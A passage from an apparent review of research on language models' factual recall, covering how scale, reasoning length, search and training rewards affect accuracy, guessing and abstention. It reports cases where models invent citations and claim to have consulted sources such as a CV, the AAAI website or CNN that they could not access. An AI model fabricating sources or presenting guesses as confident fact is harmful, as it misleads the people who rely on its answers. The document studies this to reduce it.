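### Where a straight line and an S-curve part

Li's tiers can't show the exact shape of the rise because they depend too much on the six models that define them. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured a topic's obscurity independently of any model, by counting the works on it listed in the database OpenAlex. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, with 8.6 million works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

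A program compared each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with real records and subtracted points for details that contradicted them. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the work was to the topic. The first author co-founded the company that makes the checking program, so his co-authors ran the comparison with human judges. The program never accepted an invented reference as real, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained some error.

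The scores followed this formula, where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues fitted it to 16 models from four families, leaving out mixture-of-experts models and models of unknown size. The fit explains 60% of the variation in scores, of which size alone accounts for 42 percentage points. Within single families the fits explain 74–94%, though each family has only three to six models.

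Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, for example, scored 0.32 and 0.05 respectively.

The two coefficients imply that having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the size of the model. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of repeating a single fact ten times, because a topic with more works also has more facts to learn.

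Small models produced few real references. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave 215 references, and the program could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 different surnames for first authors, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

Larger models gave real references to less-cited works. The median real reference from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion.

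Smith and colleagues explain the S-shape through interference. A model stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so their representations overlap, and recalling one fact brings up noise from others. More mentions strengthen a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the noise. They use this explanation to motivate the formula but don't claim to derive it, so other mechanisms might produce a similar curve. For example, the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies would also give a flat start followed by a rise.

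The slope of this curve, in points per tenfold increase in model size, is 148 × q × (1 − q), where q is the current score as a fraction. The slope is 37 points at a score of 50%, but only 7 points at 5% or 95%. The next table compares the curve for a topic with 10,000 works to its tangent at 50%.

| Parameters | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3% | −34% |
| 10 billion | 13% | 3% |
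| 100 billion | 40% | 40% |
| 1 trillion | 75% | 77% |
| 10 trillion | 93% | 114% |
| 100 trillion | 98% | 151% |

Between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the two differ by less than 3 points, so you couldn't tell them apart using scattered data there. Outside that range, the line soon gives impossible values.

The quintillion-parameter forecast probably extended a straight line from the lower end of such a curve. The earlier comparison of the line and the curve used an invented curve, but Smith and colleagues' formula allows a comparison based on real results. For the topic with only 32 works, a straight line fitted to the formula's values at the six BLOOM sizes reaches 60% at about 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters. The curve reaches 60% at about 2 × 10¹², a thousandth as many.

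This doesn't give us a corrected forecast. Smith and colleagues let each model choose its references, so it could name the works it had learned best, which is easier than answering a question about a particular obscure work. They also didn't count documents in any model's training text. The line fits worse in this example than in the BLOOM data (R² of 0.90 instead of 0.98), so the real curve for those questions was probably less bent over that range. Still, the direction of the error is clear, and it can easily reach a factor of a thousand.

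Near the top of the curve, a straight line instead underestimates how much larger a model must be to gain the last few points. By the formula, going from 50% to 90% takes a model 30 times as large, and going from 90% to 99% takes a further 42-fold increase.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, a small discrepancy for an extrapolation of this kind. Both figures are far larger than the parameter counts of 2026's open models, but at least 20,000 times smaller than a quintillion.

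### When a wrong answer hides a stored fact

Abstention is one reason a model may not give a fact it has stored. On the fifth tier of Li's questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 77% right. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, got 15% right, abstained on about 85% and gave almost no wrong answers. It seems unlikely that the successor had lost that much knowledge.

Abstention also complicates the effect of reasoning. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before it answers. Thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, with most of the gain on the third and fourth tiers and none on the seventh. The changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.

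Some of the largest changes are mainly changes in how often the model answers. Without thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro abstained on nearly two thirds of the fifth-tier questions and got 34% right. With thinking, it abstained on about 4% and got 84% right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained more with thinking, on about half of these questions compared with 15% without it. An average gain of 2 points is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking helps a model to recall.

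In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate encoding from recall. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

The test for encoding recreates the context in which the model was probably trained on the fact. For example, if the fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model gets the article's text up to the club's name, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In a second version, a question about the fact replaces the last sentence. If the model passes either version, it counts as having encoded the fact. Thinking is always off in these tests so that the model can't infer the answer from other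 facts.

To test recall, the researchers remove the article and ask a direct question ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?") and its reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"), each in two wordings. They count a model as knowing the fact only if it passes all four versions.

In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the one with 27 billion failed to encode only 23%. As encoding improved, recall failures became more common, peaking at 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale improves storage more than access.

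However, recall failures rise partly because the models have encoded more facts. A model that has encoded only 15% of the facts can have recall failures on at most that 15%. As it encodes more, its recall failures can increase even if it recalls the same share of what it has stored.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with thinking.

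### How large the gap between storage and recall is

The definitions make the gap look larger than it is. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the article, and that the results were independent. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though it was no worse at recall than at encoding.

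Results on the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. A less strict comparison also leaves a substantial gap. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer 83% of the direct questions, which ran in the same direction as the article, and 74% of the reversed ones.

Multiple-choice questions provide further evidence that models have stored the facts. When models only had to pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. A model that can't name the band when given the club can often recognise it among the options. Changing the wording of a question made no significant difference, so awkward phrasing doesn't explain the failures.

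For rare facts, most of the shortfall was in recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the fifth of Wikipedia pages with the fewest views with facts from the fifth with the most. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking:

| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
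| All facts encoded and recalled | 84% | 60% | 24 points |

The last row is the product of the two above it. If Gemini 3 Pro had encoded the same share of rare facts as of popular ones, but still recalled only 63.3% of those it encoded, it would have known 63% of the rare facts instead of 60%. Better encoding would have closed only about 3 points of the 24-point gap.

Requiring a pass on all four questions also widens this gap. If the four results were independent, recall rates of 84.6% and 63.3% would correspond to about 96% and 89% on a single question, a gap of 7 points. The true gap on one question is probably between 7 and 21 points. That is probably still larger than the gap in encoding, but the evidence that recall is the main problem is weaker than it looks in the table.

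Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This difference supports the encoding test, because it shows that passing the test predicts something about a model's later answers. Thinking also helped more where recall was weaker. For Gemini 3 Pro it added 20 points on rarely viewed pages and 11 on popular ones. (How a chain of thought can bring back a single stored fact is a matter for the next section.)

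### Nearly everything stored, a quarter answered

The best models have encoded 95–98% of one set of facts but answer only about a quarter of the rarest tier in another. These results are compatible because the two sets, and the tests used on them, are very different.

Every fact in WikiProfile comes from a Wikipedia article. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia extra weight in their training text, and many other websites copy it, so even a rarely viewed page may have appeared many times in a model's training. Calderon and colleagues also discarded facts for which a web search turned up more than one answer, which probably removed some of the most obscure subjects. They acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their findings may not hold elsewhere.

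Li's seventh tier contains only questions that six models, including two of the strongest at the time, failed to answer. They include questions about the fields of researchers whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, though some of the tier's subjects have Wikipedia articles. A score of 22–28% on this tier therefore doesn't estimate what share of all questions about rare facts a model can answer. Even if the six models could have answered 99% of them, the tier would consist of questions from the remaining 1%.

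The encoding test also gives a model much more help. It supplies a hundred words from the right article, which narrow down the answer and may recreate the context in which the model learned it. They may sometimes make the answer guessable, though the researchers tried to exclude such cases. Li asks a single question without any article, which is closer to the recall test. Gemini 3 Pro passed the recall test on about 60% of rarely viewed facts, even though passing required four correct answers. The lack of context therefore explains only part of the difference, and the rest must come mainly from the choice of facts.

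Nobody has tested how many of the seventh-tier facts models encode, but the effect of thinking gives indirect evidence. Thinking recovers about half of the facts that a model has encoded but can't recall without it, and few of those it hasn't encoded. On the seventh tier it recovers almost nothing. The simplest explanation is that most of these facts were never encoded, although wrong reference answers would produce the same result.

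As models grow, their accuracy improves first on better-known facts and later on rarer ones. For facts of a given obscurity, accuracy is very low until a model reaches a certain size, then rises steeply over the next one or two tenfold increases. Further growth mostly helps with rarer facts. The strongest models have already made most of this gain on facts found in Wikipedia, where improving recall now seems likely to help more than storing more facts, but they have only begun to make it on the facts in Li's rarest tier.

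## What reasoning before the answer changes

A few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer usually raise a model's accuracy (A) by helping it recall facts it would otherwise miss. Thousands more rarely help further and mainly change the guess rate (g), more often raising it than lowering it. The model then often answers questions it would otherwise have declined, and gets most of them wrong.

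The two most detailed investigations seem to contradict each other, mostly because they made different comparisons. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning gives models access to facts that are almost unreachable without it, while Zhao and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is not yet effective for questions of this kind.

### Switching reasoning on and off

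Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without reasoning. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so a difference in accuracy can't come from stored facts. The researchers asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a benchmark built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

They drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of the 100 answers are correct, then

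pass@k = 1 − C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a question with only two correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both benchmarks, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

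A high pass@k can also come from varied guessing. A model that picks birthdays at random has a 24% chance of hitting the right one within 100 tries. If it guesses among 20 plausible years, one of which is right, the chance is over 99%. Gekhman and colleagues limited this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing four kinds of question with many possible answers. Ordinary accuracy rose too, which more varied guessing wouldn't explain. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason were more consistently correct on a given question when they could reason before answering, whereas varied guessing would make their answers less consistent.

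One might expect reasoning to help by breaking a complicated question into steps. But about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions require only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the complex ones. (There were few of those, so the comparison is imprecise.)

### Meaningless text and related facts

To find out how reasoning helps with a single fact, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. When Flash answered after this filler, its accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%.

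Filler can help because a model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so more tokens before the answer allow more computation, even if the words mean nothing. Flash might also work better just from being in reasoning mode, so the researchers tried including the filler sentence only once. Flash did worse than it had with the full-length filler, so length mattered too.

On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved pass@k up to about 2,048 tokens, but pass@k then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar rise and decline with filler on other tasks, including systems of equations.

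With its real reasoning, Flash scored 27.9% on 975 of the SimpleQA Verified questions and 56.9% on 961 of the EntityQuestions ones. Filler alone produced at least three fifths of the gain in ordinary accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and at least three quarters on EntityQuestions, whatever Flash scored on the few remaining questions. Filler fell further short of real reasoning at higher values of k, so the content of the reasoning must also matter.

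That content included candidate answers, plans for a web search that the model couldn't run, and facts related to the question, but rarely a step-by-step derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer, an effect they call factual priming.

They tested this by extracting the facts from each trace (the written-out reasoning) and removing any that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's own answer. Flash then answered the questions with only the remaining facts provided. It did considerably better than with filler of the same length, even with reasoning switched off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with a short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

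For example, with reasoning off, Flash named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the list but left out the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When they gave it filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

This example is unusually favourable to priming because a list of the first nine kings leads straight to the tenth, while no such sequence leads to an obscure person's birthday. But the overall result held in a stricter test, in which the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

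*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. Training models to write down connecting facts before answering improved their accuracy, although the models also received some retrieved facts as cues.

### When the related facts are false

The model generates these related facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in all 100 of Flash's traces for each question. They called a trace "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was false. They discarded traces that had no facts or had facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute.

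| | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap must come from the difficulty of the questions, because obscure subjects make both the reasoning and the answer more likely to be wrong. The checker's instructions were to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, which probably widened the gap by penalising true but poorly documented facts.

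The researchers therefore also compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They plotted the share of correct answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones, and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. A slope of 1 would suggest that hallucinations in the trace had no effect on the share of correct answers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the share for clean traces may come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line even if the true shares are equal. A false fact in the reasoning probably makes a wrong answer more likely, but we can't tell from these slopes by how much. The comparison also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

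Keeping only the reasoning traces that contained at least one fact and no incorrect ones would modestly raise Flash's accuracy, from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In practice, however, a checker with web search could look up the answer directly.

### Making the reasoning longer

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied the effect of making reasoning models reason for longer. They tested 14 models on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly look up, and 824 from FRAMES, which requires combining several facts. For some models, they raised the reasoning effort setting or the thinking token limit. For others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

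For most models, accuracy stayed roughly flat as reasoning effort increased. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy on any of the three tests. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort.

The clearest exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024. The 256-token limit often cut off their reasoning. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

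The share of wrong answers changed more than the share of correct ones. On SimpleQA, the wrong-answer share (H) rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Despite an instruction in the prompt to answer only if sure, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were on questions it had declined at low effort.

That 95% partly reflects how few questions the model gets right, which leaves it few correct answers to lose. The flat accuracy is more informative, because the model attempted many more questions at high effort with almost no net gain in correct answers.

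Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned longer. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points at higher effort, but 93.1% of the answers that stopped being wrong became abstentions. The share for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, fell by over 12 points, and 88.8% of the answers that stopped being wrong became abstentions. Longer reasoning made both models more cautious but didn't help them recall many more facts.

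### How a guess hardens into an answer

Zhao and colleagues looked at gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to see why it answered more often. One question was when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist in Toronto, became a fellow of the AI association AAAI. At low effort, the reasoning mentions 2011, 2012 and 2014 and ends with "I don't know".

At high effort, the model considers 2008 and 2004 in its reasoning before settling on "maybe in 2005". It then cites a line from Mylopoulos's CV and an entry on the AAAI website, though it could not consult either. Eventually it writes "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and answers 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

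The trace contains the invented claim that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which had already ruled out the correct year. Gekhman and colleagues counted false intermediate facts of this kind.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked for the size of a bond in a 2006 Florida criminal case. With a limit of 256 tokens, its reasoning stopped before it reached a figure, and it abstained. With 512 tokens, it described finding a figure of $2 million in CNN, the *New York Times* and court summaries, although it had no access to them, and gave that as its answer. The correct figure was $3,000.

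Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, by analogy with people who look for support for what they already believe. It may happen because everything a model writes becomes part of its input. Once the model has written "2005" several times, along with supposed sources, it becomes more likely to repeat that date, even if none of the sources exist.

They also report that gpt-oss-20b's eventual wrong answer appears proportionally earlier in longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, it first appears 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort traces are over eight times as long, so the wrong answer appears after roughly three times as much text. Much more text also follows its first appearance at high effort. That text could be checking or rationalising, and the published examples contain both.

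Other work suggests that reasoning can be persuasive even when wrong. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged answers to Natural Questions items and accepted 57.8% as correct, although only 23.2% were. It accepted more when it also saw the reasoning behind them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models asked to detect hallucinations replied "uncertain" less often in thinking mode but also caught more of the hallucinations.

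Longer reasoning does not always produce overconfidence. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), models with long reasoning were less overconfident than those with short reasoning on tasks with many correct solutions, and their confidence fell as the tasks became harder. *DERELAB* (2026) tests how models update their beliefs after new evidence. It finds confirmation bias in nearly every model, but almost none in Qwen3-32B with extended thinking on one of the two kinds of task.

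These tasks give a model something to check its reasoning against, such as the stated evidence or the conditions that a solution must meet. A model asked for the year of a fellowship can check its guess only against its own memory. This may be why longer reasoning reduces bias on these tasks and seems to increase it on factual recall, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

### A limit on what thinking can recover

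Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why more thinking can't always help. Let B be a person's birthday, M the trained model, T all the text that the model generates while thinking, and R its final answer. Without search, B can influence T only through M, and R only through T:

B → M → T → R.

Mutual information, written I(B; R), is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about B. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem by which no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point. It follows that

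I(B; R) ≤ I(B; T) ≤ I(B; M).

The final answer can't contain more information about the birthday than the model already had, whether the model produces one long chain of thought or makes any number of separate attempts.

Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers, then

P(R ≠ B) ≥ 1 − (I(B; M) + 1) / log₂ m.

For birthdays, m is 365 and log₂ m is 8.51. If the model holds no information about the date, the probability that it doesn't give the correct answer is at least 1 − 1/8.51, or 88%. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 12%, however long its reasoning is.

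The real limit in this case is far lower, since a blind guess is right once in 365 times, or 0.3%. Most of the difference comes from a simplification in the proof, which replaces a quantity close to zero with its maximum of one bit. Without it, the ceiling falls from 12% to about 0.7%. The bound is also loose when a model has partial information. Knowing the month provides 3.6 bits, for which the formula allows 54% accuracy, but a guess within the correct month is right only about 3% of the time.

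The theorem doesn't determine how often a model hallucinates, because the bound counts an abstention as a failure to give the correct answer. A model with no information about any birthday could abstain every time, with a guess rate of 0%, or name a date every time, with a guess rate close to 100%. Zhao and colleagues derive a second bound that makes this explicit:

H ≥ (share of questions answered) − (I(B; M) + 1) / log₂ m.

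A model that has no information about the dates and answers every question must get at least 88% of them wrong. If it answers only half, it must still get at least 38% of all the questions wrong. The theorem takes the share of questions answered as given, so it doesn't predict whether longer thinking will raise that share. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat that part of their explanation as an observation.

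The theorem also doesn't establish how much information a real model holds. The ceiling is the same with no thinking as with 10,000 tokens of it, but a model that answers well below the ceiling can still improve by thinking. Gekhman and colleagues' results are evidence that models often answer below it, so the two papers are compatible on this point. Zhao and colleagues call a question "compute-limited" if the model holds enough information but hasn't used it, and "information-limited" if the model doesn't hold enough.

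### Giving the model something new to read

Unlike reasoning, search adds information from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard questions that combine several obscure clues. For one question, the model must identify an animated film discussed in a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

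With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy did not change with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the share of wrong answers rose by over 10 points.

When GPT-5 mini thought longer with search, its guess rate fell from 28% to 17%. If the rate had stayed at 28%, the gain in accuracy would have reduced the share of wrong answers only to about 13%. So the model both found more answers and guessed less on the questions it still couldn't answer. Longer thinking therefore doesn't always make the model guess more, although it did without search.

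### Some thinking against none, and more against some

Zhao and colleagues' appendix contains a comparison much closer to that of Gekhman and colleagues. It sets six models with no thinking, or almost none, against the same models with a modest amount, typically 200 to 600 tokens. These are the results on SimpleQA, with the guess rates calculated from them:

| Model | Accuracy, A | Wrong-answer share, H | Guess rate, g |
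|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 31% → 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 33% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 49% → 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 80% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 51% → 34% |

Accuracy rose for four of the six models and doubled for GPT-5. So Zhao and colleagues' data are consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' claim that some thinking is better than none for recall. Zhao and colleagues' negative conclusion is about adding a few thousand more tokens of thinking after that.

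The effect on guessing varied widely. Qwen3-8B recalled no more with thinking but guessed far less, while Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more and guessed almost twice as often. (The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are less reliable, because its prompt for thinking mode differed and told it to use up its thinking tokens.)

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini guessed less with a little thinking, but guessing rose again with longer thinking. GPT-5's guess rate fell from 31% to 25% with a little thinking. At high effort its wrong-answer share was about 9 points higher, which puts its guess rate at roughly 40% if accuracy stayed about the same. On the same assumption, GPT-5 mini's guess rate fell from 97% to 52%, then rose to over 70%. A single figure for the effect of reasoning on hallucination would not show this reversal.

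### One answer or the best of a hundred

The two groups also define success differently. Pass@100 counts a question as solved if at least one of 100 answers is correct, but a user normally sees only one answer and couldn't tell which to trust if shown all 100.

Zhao and colleagues used a common method of combining answers, taking the most frequent one from up to 15 answers per question. Accuracy barely changed for most models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA. A correct answer that appears in two attempts out of 100 raises pass@100, but this method won't select it if a wrong answer appears more often.

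Voting reduced wrong answers for all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the reduction again came from abstentions. When a model doesn't know a date, its guesses tend to vary between attempts, so "I don't know" can more easily win the vote. A single long chain of thought that uses the same amount of computation lacks this safeguard, because an early guess can influence everything after it.

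Gekhman and colleagues' results are mainly evidence of what models could recall with better training or a better way to choose among answers. For an ordinary user, the relevant figure is the smaller gain in accuracy on a single answer.

### Stored facts and missing ones

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps much more with facts a model has encoded than with facts it hasn't.

The Qwen3 models in the table fit this pattern. Thinking did not improve their accuracy on SimpleQA, where they answered only about 4% of the questions correctly, but raised it by 9 to 10 points on FRAMES, where many questions combine better-known facts.

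*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a separate test of Qwen3-8B. Thinking raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on TriviaQA, but only from 4.2% to 5.0% on SimpleQA.

The small net gain on TriviaQA conceals larger changes in both directions. Thinking corrected answers to 11.7% of the questions and spoiled correct answers to another 7.5%. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models of other sizes:

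| Qwen3 model | Wrong answers corrected, share of all questions | Correct answers spoiled, share of all questions | Share of previously correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14% |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10% |

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question even without thinking. But when a correct answer becomes wrong with thinking, the reasoning often contains phrases such as "but I'm getting confused". In one case, a model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when it didn't think first, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

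Larger models lost a smaller share of their correct answers this way, probably in part because they know the facts more securely. Models know rare facts least securely, so thinking may both introduce and correct more errors on questions about them. TriviaQA contains too many well-known facts to test this properly.

### Newer models and higher effort settings

Results from 2026 suggest that accuracy still levels off at high effort. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 66% accuracy on its second-highest effort setting and 67% on its highest. An earlier edition of the page lists GPT-5.5 at 56% and 57% on its top two settings. These comparisons cover only the upper end of the effort range, where Zhao and colleagues would expect little change.

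The pattern also appears in tests that don't depend on remembered facts. In *MemoReason* (2026), which asks questions about a supplied text, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on factual passages rose from 90.8% at low reasoning effort to 94.3% at medium, then fell to 92.7% at high. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in artificial grid worlds, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was about 5% at every reasoning setting, from none to high.

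This may be partly because models haven't learned to reason well about what they remember. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to closed-book questions for reasoning models. This raised gpt-oss-20b's scores by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same prompt didn't help with mathematics, and Ma and Hewitt suggest this is because reinforcement learning had already taught the models to reason effectively in that area.

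A similar explanation may apply to abstention. Grok-3 mini and gpt-oss-20b received the same questions and the same instruction to answer only if sure. With more thinking, one model abstained more and the other guessed more. Thinking time alone can't explain these opposite effects, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

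## How training rewards guessing or abstaining

If a model earns a point for each correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing can raise its score but never lower it. Small open models trained with such rewards almost stop abstaining, which pushes the guess rate (g) towards 100%. In one set of experiments, deducting a point for each wrong answer restored abstention but modestly reduced the number of correct answers. Developers of the largest models don't publish the rewards they use in training, so it is much less clear how much the same incentive explains those models' guessing.

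### The price of a wrong answer

Let p be the probability that a model's best answer to a question is right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is never worse. A model that guesses 365 people's birthdays at random will get about one right on average. It will score about one point more than a model that always abstains, even though it gives about 364 wrong dates.

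A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected reward for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At 90% the expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and at exactly 75% it is zero.

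This threshold comes from Kalai and colleagues. Their 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), corrects it to 3. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point per wrong answer, so its threshold is 50%.

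Most benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rate an abstention below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods, so a benchmark can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on its questions.

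Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with known marking rules.

### How the incentive reaches the parameters

The calculation above describes the best strategy, but training may not find it. Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each question several times. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

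Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at a question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and four are abstentions. The table gives each attempt's reward minus the average. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.)

| Reward for correct / wrong / abstaining | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
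| 1 / −1 / 0 | +1.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The first reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score. The six answers get a total push of 2 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = +0.8, while the four abstentions get −0.8, so the model learns to answer more often. The second reward makes abstaining more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which corresponds to the 50% threshold.

If a model attempts a question ten times and no attempt is correct, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is zero for all ten attempts, so the model learns nothing from the question. This reward therefore doesn't directly teach the model to guess about the rarest facts. The model learns to answer on questions it sometimes gets right, and the habit may then spread to questions it has no chance of getting right.

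Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that if a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, it never earns a reward and so gets no training signal to change its answer. The same argument applies to a model that always abstains.

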